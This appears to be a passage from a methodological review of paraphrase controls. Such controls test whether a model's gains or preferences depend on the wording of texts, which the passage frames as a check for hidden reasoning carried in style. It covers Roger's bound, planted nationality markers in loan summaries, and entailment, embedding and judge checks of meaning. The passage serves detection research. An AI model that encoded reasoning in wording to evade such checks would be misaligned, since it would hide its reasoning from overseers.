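Let W be the number of points that wording contributes to accuracy, and let b be the fraction of the link between wording and score that paraphrasing breaks. Paraphrasing may also cost c points for other reasons, such as lost facts. The measured gap is then:

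gap = b × W + c

If b is at least f, and c is not negative, then the gap is at least f × W. Dividing by f gives the limit:

W ≤ gap / f

Roger took f to be 0.2. With a gap of 1.4 points, wording contributes at most 1.4/0.2, or 7 points, which is small compared with the 50 or more points that reasoning adds. He said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would concern him much more. By the same formula, wording could then contribute up to 25 points, about half the benefit of reasoning.

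The choice of 0.2 rests on his reading of the paraphrases. Much of the style had become uniform, and the temperature of 1 added random variation, so he would have been very surprised if less than a fifth of the link had been broken. This is a reasonable judgement but not a measurement, and the limit is very sensitive to it:

| Smallest fraction broken (f) | Most that wording could contribute |
|---|---|
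| 1.0 | 1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 2.8 points |
| 0.2 | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 14 points |
| 0.03 | 47 points |

The derivation also assumes that breaking a fifth of the link removes a fifth of the points. That fails if the text carries the same signal in several places. If a model marks a result with a list style, a heading and a word choice, it could lose one of the three and still recover the result. The gap would then be close to zero even though wording mattered a great deal.

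The value of c could also be negative. A more uniform style may be easier to learn from, as Chandra and colleagues' results with Gemma suggest, which would hide part of the loss. The false "This is wrong" sentences probably have the opposite effect, making the limit higher than it needs to be.

Dividing the gap by 0.2 also multiplies its chance error by five. Roger's accuracies came from 1,500 samples. If both copies were about 80% accurate and their errors were independent, the uncertainty in the gap would be about 3 points either way. The data would then be compatible with a true gap of 4.3 points, which would raise the limit to about 21 points. Testing both copies on the same problems may reduce this uncertainty. Roger called the argument a rough sketch. He also noted that a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the benefit. If so, comparing 7 points with 50 understates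 what a model could do with hidden reasoning.

### Planted signals in loan summaries

To test whether this kind of paraphrasing removes what it is meant to remove, Anwar and colleagues used planted signals in summaries of loan applications. The reader model had to accept or reject each application. In this artificial data set, the correct decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The applicant's finances alone indicated the correct decision about 70% of the time.

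Each summary carried one of six markers that stood for the applicant's nationality. Two were in the layout, two in the choice of words or grammar, and two in the content. For example, one content marker was to present the same education and job as a strength for English applicants and a weakness for Welsh ones. The reader knew what the markers meant and scored 100% on the original summaries for each of the six.

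A model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each marker, once with a milder prompt and once with a stronger one. The milder prompt, which the team adapted from Roger's, asked for a standard style that kept every detail and the existing structure. The stronger prompt asked for changes to formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure that preserved the content. In the table, a 2-gram is new if it does not occur in the original. The figures for damaged content come from a language model that compared 100 originals for each marker with their paraphrases.

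| Marker | Reader's accuracy, milder prompt | Reader's accuracy, stronger prompt | New 2-grams, milder | New 2-grams, stronger | Content damaged, milder | Content damaged, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in upper or lower case | 100% | 61% | 43% | 70% | 2% | 12% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 42% | 75% | 4% | 12% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 27% | 84% | 5% | 24% |
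| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 42% | 73% | 0% | 16% |
| Neutral summary, or doubts about matters not in the application | 100% | 95% | 34% | 68% | 3% | 19% |
| Same facts presented as strengths or weaknesses | 100% | 100% | 54% | 83% | 6% | 14% |

A reader guessing at random would score 50%. By that standard, the milder prompt fully removed one of the six markers, the choice between active and passive sentences. It partly removed a second, the choice between "employment" and "job", and barely affected the other four.

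The amount of new wording did not predict whether a marker would survive. The milder prompt made 42% of the 2-grams new in the texts marked by active or passive voice, which destroyed the marker. It made 43% new in the texts marked by upper-case headings, and that marker still worked perfectly. The stronger prompt made 83% new in the summaries that presented facts as strengths or weaknesses, and the reader still scored 100%.

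These results give a way to check Roger's choice of f. If 100% means that the marker is intact and 50% that it has gone, the milder prompt removed these shares:

- none of the heading marker or the two content markers
- 8% of the list marker
- 32% of the "employment" or "job" marker
- all of the active or passive marker

The assumption that paraphrasing breaks at least 20% of the link therefore holds for two of the six markers. For the list marker, where paraphrasing removes 8%, a gap of 1.4 points would allow wording to contribute up to 17.5 points. Where paraphrasing removes nothing, there is no limit. Roger's value may still be right for his experiment, because his paraphraser was a different model working on maths, and loan summaries leave more room for choices of content. These results show that f can be measured with planted signals instead of estimated by eye, and that one value may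 not hold for every kind of wording.

The 38% score for the "employment" or "job" marker is worse than guessing, so the paraphrases often led the reader to the wrong answer. This could happen if the paraphraser tended to replace "job" with "employment" and "employment" with something else. Such a swap misleads a reader that still applies the original rule, but a model trained on the paraphrases could learn the new pattern and use it just as well. A training experiment like Roger's therefore needs a paraphraser that gives both versions the same wording or varies the wording at random, while an ordinary paraphrase control can also use a consistent swap.

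### What the stronger prompt cost

The stronger prompt damaged content relevant to the loan decision in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the marker, compared with 0% to 6% for the milder one. In the damaged summaries, "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", "12 years" became "a decade and a half", and "full-time" became "permanent". One paraphrase overstated expenses twelvefold by changing $18,742 a year to $18,742 a month.

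Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote the paraphrases and was also the judge that found the damage, so it may have missed some errors. Anwar and colleagues also measured the damage without a judge. They used 2,000 ordinary summaries as the plain text and had a second reader, which did not know any of the markers, decide on them before and after paraphrasing.

| Ordinary summaries | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the right answer was accept | Accuracy when the right answer was reject |
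|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Milder prompt | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Stronger prompt | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The overall loss of 3 points combines a gain of 3 points on good applications with a loss of 8 on bad ones. The stronger prompt tended to blur the high expenses and other warning signs that justify a rejection, so the second reader accepted more often. An experimenter who subtracted only the average loss caused by paraphrasing would miss this bias. If the optimised texts in a study contain more exact figures or warnings than the plain ones, they will lose more from a heavy rewrite even when they contain no quirk.

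Anwar and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is a poor test for hidden reasoning, because either result has an innocent and a worrying explanation. This is fair for an experiment with one paraphraser and no further arms. It is less convincing when the experimenter has also planted signals to see what the paraphraser removes and paraphrased a plain text to see what it damages. Their results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not that it always will. The paraphraser was also the model on which the reader was based, and an unrelated one might have removed more. Anwar and colleagues also caution that they planted clean, single markers, while signals that arise by accident in training may be noisier and easier to destroy.

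They prefer to compare the first reader with the second on the same text. On the original summaries, the first reader's accuracy was 27 to 52 points higher, so the comparison detected all six markers. After the stronger paraphrase, the advantage was still 42 and 30 points for the two content markers but shrank to 13 and 8 points for the layout markers. The advantage became negative for the two markers in words and grammar, because the first reader had come to rely on the marker and did worse without it than a reader that used the finances.

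This comparison also has errors. The second reader scored 48% on the summaries with marked headings, far below the 70% achievable from the finances. Those summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones it had seen before. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, so much of the apparent advantage came from the unfamiliar style, not the marker.

### Signals in the choice of content

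Neither prompt removed the content markers, and a perfect paraphraser would not have removed them either. As with the market and the mirror in Dingeto's stories, the signal is part of what a faithful paraphrase has to keep. If M(x) is the meaning of a text x, p(x) is its paraphrase and s is a signal that depends only on meaning, then:

M(p(x)) = M(x), and therefore s(M(p(x))) = s(M(x))

Deleting the claims that carry the signal would remove it, but the result would be an edited text and not a paraphrase.

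Wording and content are not always easy to separate. The loan summaries that presented a degree as a strength made different claims from those that presented it as a weakness, but largely through tone. A paraphraser could be told to keep the writer's attitude or to give only the facts in neutral language. The second instruction would probably remove the marker, but it would also remove judgements that a reader could legitimately use. Experimenters should decide before the experiment whether attitude and emphasis count as meaning.

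### Strict limits in a study of citations

A paraphrase can share very little wording with the original without losing much meaning, at least for short texts. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which papers language models cite when they can choose freely, in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* Each prompt gave a model 30 papers drawn at random from a set of 120, with real titles and abstracts but invented authors, and let it cite up to ten. Eleven models from three developers all favoured much the same papers.

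The models might have recognised the wording of abstracts they had seen in training. To test this, the team had each of the eleven models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts. GPT-5 mini then repeated the task once with each set of rewrites, with the same papers in the same order as before. These abstracts had not been optimised for GPT-5 mini, so there was no optimisation gain that could survive or disappear after paraphrasing. The team instead measured how often GPT-5 mini cited each paper when shown it, compared with random choice, and correlated these preferences before and after paraphrasing, correcting for chance error.

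To be valid, a set of rewrites had to meet limits on both wording and meaning. It could share at most 5% of its 5-grams with the originals on average, and its length had to stay within 15% of the originals' length. Content scores for the rewritten abstracts also had to correlate above 0.95 with the scores for the originals. Each row of the table shows one paraphraser.

| 5-gram overlap | Content correlation | Length change | Correlation with original preferences | Result of the checks |
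|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.950 | −2.4% | 0.95 | Narrow miss |
| 0.012 | 0.933 | −18.7% | 0.92 | Failed: meaning and length |
| 0.013 | 0.933 | −15.2% | 0.93 | Failed: meaning and length |
| 0.015 | 0.959 | +0.6% | 0.96 | Passed |
| 0.023 | 0.958 | −7.8% | 0.96 | Passed |
| 0.040 | 0.962 | −1.8% | 0.98 | Passed |
| 0.045 | 0.984 | +3.2% | 1.00 | Passed |
| 0.050 | 0.976 | −4.1% | 0.97 | Narrow miss |
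| 0.056 | 0.973 | +0.3% | 0.97 | Narrow miss |
| 0.137 | 0.981 | −7.5% | 1.00 | Failed: too much wording kept |
| 0.148 | 0.975 | −3.0% | 0.99 | Failed: too much wording kept |

Only four of the eleven paraphrasers passed every check, although all eleven were capable models working on short texts. With those four, GPT-5 mini's preferences correlated with the original ones at 0.96 to 1.00. The preferences also agreed closely across the four paraphrasers, at 0.95 to 0.99, so the style of any single paraphraser made little difference. This is strong evidence that the preferences did not depend on remembered phrases.

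A paraphraser with a low average overlap can still fail on some abstracts. The one with a mean overlap of 0.045 kept 25% of the 5-grams in one abstract, and at least one 5-gram in 110 of the 120. This matters if a quirk is contained in a single phrase, so experimenters should report the highest overlap as well as the mean.

The keyword score is a weak check on whether meaning is preserved. It counts words such as "teacher", "student" and "distill" (the papers were about training small models to imitate large ones), subtracts the count for words such as "video" and "medical", and adjusts for length. A rewrite could reverse an abstract's main finding and keep the same score, while a faithful rewrite that replaced the keywords with synonyms would fail. Paraphrasers that keep the keywords are therefore more likely to pass. GPT-5 mini's original preferences had a correlation of 0.50 with the keyword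 score, so although the experiment makes it unlikely that whole phrases drove those preferences, it can't rule out that single technical words did.

### Plotting the score against overlap

With several paraphrasers or several strengths of rewriting, an experimenter can plot the reader's score against the remaining overlap in wording. A flat line suggests that wording matters little. If the score falls as the overlap falls, extending the line to zero overlap estimates what the score would be if none of the original wording survived.

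Alemohammad and colleagues extrapolated from their eleven paraphrasers to zero overlap and estimated a correlation of 0.96. They concluded that wording contributes at most a few points. A straight line through the rounded values in the table gives 0.95 with all eleven paraphrasers and 0.96 without the two that shortened the text too much, so excluding those two barely changes the estimate.

The small decline may not come from the change in wording, because the rewrites with the least overlap also tended to preserve the content least well. Alemohammad and colleagues treat the two lowest correlations, 0.92 and 0.93, as proof that the test can detect a change of meaning, since those paraphrasers had summarised the abstracts. But both had very low overlap, and another low-overlap paraphraser that nearly passed the checks scored only 0.95. Eleven points are too few to separate the effect of wording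 from the effect of lost content. A clearer design would have one paraphraser rewrite the same texts at several strengths, then compare rewrites that differ in overlap but do equally well on a meaning check.

Extending the line is safest when the rewrites already come close to zero, as these did. Suppose that paraphrases of the optimised study guide, which scored 80%, give these results:

| 2-gram overlap | Reader's score |
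|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 72% |

The relationship between overlap and score can't be straight over the whole range. The score falls by 2 points for every 0.1 drop in overlap, but a line with that slope gives 86% at an overlap of 1, where the unchanged guide scored 80%. There is also no reason to trust the line between 0.3 and zero. Extending it to zero gives a score of 66%. With the plain guide at 60%, the retained share would then be 0.3, half of the 0.6 that the heaviest paraphrase gives.

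Zero overlap may also be impossible, because a faithful paraphrase of a guide full of fixed terms and figures will always share some 2-grams with the original. Extending the line to zero would then give a score for a text that nobody could write. It is more useful to choose a strength of rewriting that removes most of the planted signals, confirm that the meaning is preserved at that strength, and report the score there. Comparing that score with the scores for lighter rewrites shows whether it was still falling as the rewriting got stronger.

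## Checking equivalence with entailment models and language-model judges

However light or heavy the rewriting, the experimenter has to confirm that the paraphrases kept their meaning. Checking by hand is slow, since a study with 200 texts and five paraphrases of each has 1,000 pairs to compare. Most researchers therefore use a model for at least the first check.

### Natural language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text supports another. An entailment model reads a premise, such as "The beaker holds 200 ml of acid," and a hypothesis, and gives a probability to each of three labels.

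- **Entailment:** if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis. Example: "There is acid in the beaker."
- **Contradiction:** if the premise is true, the hypothesis is false. Example: "The beaker is empty."
- **Neutral:** the premise leaves the question open. Example: "The acid is hydrochloric."

Most entailment models are fairly small language models fine-tuned on labelled sentence pairs. The labels reflect what a reader would normally infer, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

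Entailment can hold in one direction but not the other. In an example from *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but the reverse holds only if the context makes clear which dog the speaker means. Negation reverses the direction, so "I have no dog" entails "I have no chihuahua".

### The two-way test

Two texts with the same meaning should entail each other. The two-way test checks this in four steps:

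1. Choose a threshold t, such as 0.8, before seeing any results.
2. Enter the original as the premise and the paraphrase as the hypothesis, and record the probability of entailment, e(O→P).
3. Swap the two texts and record e(P→O).
4. Accept the paraphrase if the smaller probability reaches the threshold:

min(e(O→P), e(P→O)) ≥ t

Suppose the original is "The alarm sounds if the pressure passes 2 bar and the power is on." The table shows two paraphrases with invented probabilities.

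| Paraphrase | e(O→P) | e(P→O) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When the power is on, pressure above 2 bar sets off the alarm." | 0.97 | 0.96 | Pass |
| "The alarm sounds if the pressure goes above 2 bar." | 0.12 | 0.95 | Fail |

The second paraphrase omits the condition about the power. It still entails the original, because an alarm that always sounds above 2 bar also sounds when the power is on. But the original doesn't entail the paraphrase, because it doesn't specify what happens when the power is off.

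When a paraphrase drops a fact, entailment fails in the other direction. If the original is "The alarm sounds and the pump stops" and the paraphrase is "The alarm sounds", the original entails the paraphrase, but the paraphrase does not entail the original. A one-way test can catch only one of these errors, because dropping a condition makes a claim stronger while dropping a fact makes the text weaker.

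Averaging the two probabilities is also risky. The failed paraphrase averages 0.535, which would pass a threshold of 0.5.

### Origins in semantic entropy

The two-way test became widely known through semantic entropy, a way of estimating how unsure a language model is of its answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They asked a model the same question ten times and used two-way entailment to group the answers that meant the same. The uncertainty is the entropy of the groups:

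semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. If the ten answers are all versions of "It's Paris", they form one group and the entropy is zero, however much the wording varies. In tests on 30 combinations of tasks and models, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the wording.

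The test sometimes separated answers that the researchers would have grouped together. For example, a model asked when a television company launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the test put the answers in different groups, which made the model look unsure. Farquhar and colleagues count this as a probable mistake because the exact day hardly mattered. In a paraphrase control, separating the two would be correct, because a paraphrase that turns a date into a year has lost information.

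Much of the later criticism of the two-way test is similar. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) objects that the test rejected a pair of correct descriptions of mammals because one of them added "like humans and dogs". In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions. An entailment model gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29. In one pair, the short answer was "Charles Darwin" and the long one added when he published his book. Both answer the question of who wrote the book, but a paraphraser that added the date would give the reader model a new fact.

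Hoche and colleagues replaced the entailment model with one they trained to recognise when two answers to a question agree. This raised the accuracy of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. But part of the improvement probably comes from the new model ignoring extra detail, and a paraphrase control needs a check that detects such detail.

Another of their results points to a fault that does affect paraphrase controls. The entailment model scored pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" at 0.27 on average. A bare "Paris" makes no claim unless the model is given the question. Similarly, a sentence that begins "This method is faster" has no clear meaning on its own, so the experimenter should replace "this method" with the method's name or supply the preceding sentences.

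Semantic entropy groups answers by comparing them with one another. An experimenter should instead compare every paraphrase with the original, even one made by rewriting an earlier paraphrase. Otherwise small changes can add up. For example, "$11,457" might become "about $11,500" and then "about $12,000", with each step close enough to pass the check.

### Checking long texts claim by claim

Farquhar and colleagues point out that equivalence is harder to define for long passages, because two passages may agree on only some of their claims. A single label for a two-page study guide doesn't show whether one fact is missing or twenty. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers to those questions agreed with the claim.

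Their aim was to find invented facts, but splitting a text into claims also makes it possible to compare a paraphrase with its original:

1. Split the original into claims that each make sense alone.
2. Test whether the paraphrase entails each one. Those it doesn't entail are lost claims.
3. Split the paraphrase into claims in the same way.
4. Test whether the original entails each one. Those it doesn't entail are added claims.

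For example, the original might be: "The enzyme works best at 37 °C. Above 60 °C, it breaks down if the solution is acidic. Most laboratories store it at 4 °C." The paraphrase might be: "The enzyme is most active at 37 °C and breaks down above 60 °C. Most laboratories keep it in a fridge, where it lasts a month."

| Claim | Comes from | Does the other text entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme works best at 37 °C | Original | Yes |
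| The enzyme breaks down above 60 °C if the solution is acidic | Original | Yes |
| Most laboratories store the enzyme at 4 °C | Original | No (lost) |
| The enzyme is most active at 37 °C | Paraphrase | Yes |
| The enzyme breaks down above 60 °C | Paraphrase | No (added) |
| Most laboratories keep the enzyme in a fridge | Paraphrase | Yes |
| The enzyme lasts a month in a fridge | Paraphrase | No (added) |

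The paraphrase lost one of the original's three claims, and two of its own four claims are new. The missing condition about acidity shows up as an addition, because without it the paraphrase makes a broader claim than the original supports. An experimenter who checked only for lost claims would have missed it.

It is best to report the two numbers separately rather than combining them into a single "fidelity" figure, because lost claims tend to lower the reader's score and added claims can raise it.

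A model that splits a text into claims may separate a condition from the claim it limits, or change "may" to "does". Comparing each claim with the full text of the other version can catch some of these errors. If the experimenter compared the two lists of claims instead, a hedge dropped from both would go unnoticed. When the other text is very long, the experimenter can compare each claim with the few passages most likely to contain it, but must search the whole text before concluding that a claim is lost.

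A list of claims also leaves out how they connect. If a guide explains that the enzyme breaks down because the acid unfolds it, the causal link needs its own claim, and so does the order of steps in a procedure.

### Errors to look for

Some changes of meaning affect very few words, which makes them easy for any automatic check to miss.

| Change | Original | Faulty paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "The reaction takes 12 minutes." | "The reaction takes 21 minutes." |
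| Negation | "The seal is not safe above 2 bar." | "The seal is safe above 2 bar." |
| Scope | "Only trained staff open the valve." | "Trained staff only open the valve." |
| Hedging | "The treatment may shorten recovery." | "The treatment shortens recovery." |
| Emphasis | "The method is fast, but it damages samples." | "The method damages samples, but it is fast." |

**Numbers.** A simple program can list the numbers and units in both texts and flag any that differ. It needs rules to allow harmless changes, such as rewriting "120 seconds" as "2 minutes". It also won't detect numbers attached to the wrong things, such as when a paraphraser swaps the temperatures of two samples, because the lists still match. Rounding, which damaged some of the loan summaries described earlier, is a one-way error because the exact figure entails the rounded one but not the reverse.

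**Negation.** A program can also count words such as "not", "never", "unless" and "without" in the original and the paraphrase. A difference in the counts is only a reason to look more closely, because "not safe" and "dangerous" can mean the same thing.

**Scope** is what a word such as "only" or "all" applies to. In the table, the original is about who opens the valve, and the paraphrase is about what the trained staff do. Both sentences contain the same words, so a check based on shared vocabulary would find no difference. Splitting the text into explicit claims helps because the splitter has to write "Nobody except trained staff opens the valve".

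**Hedging.** If a paraphrase drops the word "may", the entailment check should fail in one direction, just as it should when a paraphrase drops a condition. But a lenient entailment model or judge may accept the two sentences as equivalent. An experimenter can check separately whether each claim has the same degree of certainty in both texts.

**Emphasis and order** are harder to check. The two sentences in the table entail each other, so a strict logical test should pass them, yet the first seems to advise against the method and the second to recommend it. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which the two-way test rejected two accurate descriptions of heating ice because they presented the information in a different order. If the experimenter has decided that emphasis counts as meaning, checking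 it requires a separate question, such as "Which option does the text recommend?"

### Instructions

"Do not open the valve until the pressure falls below 2 bar" is neither true nor false, so entailment doesn't strictly apply. Entailment models will still return a label for it, but it is unclear what the label means. A better test is whether the same actions comply with both texts. If C(x) is the set of actions that comply with instruction x, the original O and the paraphrase P are equivalent when:

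C(O) = C(P)

Nobody can list every possible action, so the experimenter chooses cases near the limits of the instruction. The table lists such cases for the earlier heavy paraphrase, "Open the valve only once the pressure has dropped under 2 bar."

| Action | Complies with the original? | Complies with the paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the valve at 3 bar | No | No |
| Opens the valve at exactly 2 bar | No | No |
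| Opens the valve at 1.5 bar | Yes | Yes |
| Never opens the valve | Yes | Depends on the reading |

The last row shows that the paraphrase is ambiguous, since someone could read it as an order to open the valve. A judge model running this test should be given one instruction and one action at a time. If it is given both instructions together, it may treat them as equivalent by default.

For an instruction with several steps, the test cases should include answers with the right steps in the wrong order. For a vague instruction such as "Keep your answer brief", the experimenter can show a judge answers of different lengths and compare which lengths it accepts as brief under each version of the instruction.

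### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts on related subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v line up:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The method is fast and popular, but high similarity is weak evidence that two texts mean the same thing, because texts that contradict each other usually share a subject and most of their words.

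To measure how serious this is, Hoche and colleagues had a model replace the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers with a wrong one, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. For example, one altered answer named Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The average similarity between the right and wrong answers was 0.91. Using a language model's internal state as the vector was little better, giving a similarity of 0.87 for pairs that contradicted each other but ended with the same words.

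The table compares the methods on three of Hoche and colleagues' sets of pairs. The last column gives results for the same embedding model after they trained it on groups of three answers to the same question, two right and one wrong.

| Pairs | Same answer to the question? | Embedding model | Entailment model | Embedding model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key fact replaced | No | 0.91 | Not reported | 0.45 |
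| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Not reported | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare answer | Yes | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Before training, the embedding model scored contradictory answers far higher on average than answers that agreed, so no threshold could separate the two sets. Bare answers such as "Paris" are an extreme case, and ordinary paraphrases probably score much higher than 0.36, but so do ordinary errors. Training corrected the order but left the averages fairly close. The trained model's score also depends mainly on one fact, the answer to the question, so the model isn't suited to checking a whole study guide.

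These figures cast doubt on some published checks. Moore and Shah treated average similarities of 62% to 78% as confirmation that their rewritten mathematical statements had kept their meaning. GhazalBench's score of 0.906 is almost the same as the average for the answers with a wrong fact. The experiments may have used different embedding models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The paraphrases may well have been faithful, but the similarity scores don't show that they were.

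Embedding similarity is still useful for catching gross failures with little compute. It should be unusually low if a paraphraser refuses, answers the text instead of rewriting it, or changes the subject.

### Judge models and their prompts

A judge model is a general language model prompted to compare two texts. It can consider a whole passage, explain what differs and follow a definition of equivalence written for the experiment. Unlike an entailment model, it needs a prompt, and its verdict depends on that prompt.

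Published prompts vary in how precisely they define the task. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapted one from Farquhar and colleagues. It gives the question and two possible answers, asks whether the first entails the second, and allows the replies "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". Running it in both directions tests whether each answer entails the other. Other prompts ask only whether two sentences are paraphrases, which leaves the judge to decide what counts as a paraphrase. Asking for a score from 0 to 1, as Gisler and colleagues did with their 0.95 threshold, also makes the result harder to interpret, because it is unclear how much meaning is lost at a score of 0.94.

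For a paraphrase control, a good prompt would:

- ask for every claim in text A that text B doesn't support, and then the reverse
- name the details that matter, such as numbers, conditions, exceptions, degrees of certainty and the order of steps
- state whether emphasis and tone count as meaning
- ask for the list of differences before the verdict
- include an example that fails because of one small change
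- leave out which text is the original, what the experiment is for and how the reader scored.

The list of differences matters most because a person can check it against the texts, which isn't possible with a bare "yes". Repeating some comparisons with the texts in the opposite order also helps. If the verdict often changes, the judge is unreliable on those pairs.

### The comparison of 98% with 85%

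One recent study suggests that language-model judges are far better than entailment models at checking equivalence. Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026), in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, studied why speakers choose one wording over another. They took sentences of 10 to 30 words from recorded telephone conversations and split each one after its main verb. GPT-4o then wrote new endings, some meant as paraphrases of what the speaker had said and others as free continuations that could mean anything.

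To find out which endings kept the speaker's meaning, the researchers first tried two entailment models, counting "entailment" as a paraphrase and the other two labels as not a paraphrase. They then asked GPT-4o whether the sentences in each pair were paraphrases, allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply. On 400 items that people had labelled, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time (98.75% in the main text, or 395 items) and the entailment approach was right 85% of the time.

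Several features of the design make this weaker evidence than it seems for a paraphrase control.

The entailment models were apparently not run in both directions. The paper describes one label for each pair and doesn't give the direction. We can't tell from the 85% whether a two-way test would have scored higher or lower.

The sample may have contained many easy cases. The data set had three free continuations for every intended paraphrase. If the 400 items had the same mix, about 300 were free continuations, most of which were probably unrelated to the speaker's meaning. A judge that always answered "no" could then have scored around 75%. A paraphrase control needs a judge that can detect when a paraphrase has dropped a single condition, and a score of 98% on such a mix is weak evidence of that ability.

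The standard of equivalence was also loose. The prompt for writing paraphrases used "The cat jumped over the dog" as its example, and its sample paraphrases included "The cat jumped over the husky" and versions in which the cat landed smoothly or surprised the dog. The judge's prompt had one example, which accepted "a dog" as a paraphrase of "the dog". An entailment model should label many added details like the husky or the smooth landing "neutral" when the original sentence is the premise. If the people who labelled the 400 items accepted such additions as paraphrases, some of the entailment models' errors came from applying a stricter definition.

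Finally, GPT-4o had written the sentences it was judging, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

McCabe and colleagues found no such advantage for the judge. They asked GPT-4o-mini 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent", 100 times each. A person sorted the answers by meaning, and then each method did the same. The researchers measured the share of pairs of answers on which each method agreed with the person.

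| Method | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers all meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way test with an entailment model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two-way test with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embedding similarity, five settings | 0.66 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

Every pair in the last column is equivalent, so each disagreement is a pair that the method wrongly marked as different. The entailment model made this error on 11% of pairs and the judge on 20%. An experimenter whose method had similar error rates would throw away many good paraphrases.

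The two studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap with confidence. McCabe and colleagues used a smaller judge, asked it about entailment instead of paraphrase, and compared very short answers labelled by only one person. Both judges are several generations behind current models. Neither study tested long paraphrases with small errors, so neither figure can replace a check on the experimenter's own texts.

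These methods work best together. Simple programs can compare numbers and negations, and an entailment model can test the claims in both directions with little compute. A judge from a different model family can then check the claims that failed, along with some that passed.

### Equivalence for the task

Everything so far concerns general equivalence, which requires two texts to agree on everything they claim. A paraphrase control may only need the texts to be equivalent for a task, meaning that a reader could get the same answers to the task's questions from either one. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, the year and the full date are equivalent for a question about the year the service began, but not for one about the day.

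The direct way to test this is to have a different reader answer the same questions from each text:

1. Write questions that cover the facts the task depends on. Base them on the original text and don't copy them from the exam that produces the main result.
2. Add some questions that the original doesn't answer, for which the right reply is "not stated". These detect added facts.
3. Remove any question that the second reader can answer without a text.
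4. Have the second reader answer from the original and, separately, from the paraphrase, using only what the text contains.
5. Compare the answers question by question.

Total scores can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose the second reader gets 34 of 40 questions right with the original and 33 with the paraphrase. Five answers could have gone wrong while four others became right. Some changes will be due to chance, so it helps to ask each question several times. The experimenter can then examine the passages behind the changes that persist.

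The second reader must not be the reader model in the main experiment. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) suggests that, for questions and answers, two texts might count as equivalent if a prompted language model gives them identical scores. This definition is sensible for grouping answers, but in a paraphrase control, using the reader model's own score would make the test circular. Any paraphrase that lowered the score would count as a change of meaning, so the experimenter would discard the paraphrases that had removed a quirk.

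A paraphrase can fail the test of general equivalence but pass the test of task equivalence, or the reverse. The paraphrase that replaced 4 °C with "a fridge" fails the general test, but it could stay in an experiment whose exam covers only how the enzyme works. A paraphrase that drops just one of a guide's 100 claims could still fail the task test if a third of the exam questions depend on that claim. The task test can also miss a loss, because a text can help readers in ways that nobody thought to ask about. A worked example might add no facts to the guide but show the reader how to set out a calculation. Questions about facts wouldn't detect its removal, so the test should also include some new problems that need the same method.

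## Measuring the errors of an equivalence check

An equivalence check makes two kinds of error. It can accept a paraphrase that changed the meaning, or reject one that kept it. To find out how often each happens, people have to label a sample of the same pairs without seeing the check's verdicts. Suppose they label 200 pairs, drawn at random before any filtering:

| People's label | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
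|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Meaning changed | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The check accepts 95% of the good paraphrases (152 of 160) and 15% of the bad ones (6 of 40). Reporting only the overall accuracy, 93% in this example, would hide the second rate because most of the paraphrases are good. Utting and colleagues report high accuracy for their judge, for example, but readers can't tell from that figure how many of its few errors were bad paraphrases it accepted.

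*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) shows how misleading accuracy can be. It examines tests made of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be acceptable and the other not. In one test, human judges found 5.5% of the pairs faulty, but a panel of language models flagged only 1.7%. Even if every flag was correct, the panel missed more than two thirds of the faulty pairs. A check that flagged nothing would have missed all of them and still been 94.5% accurate. None of the seven automatic validators in the study did as well as three human judges.

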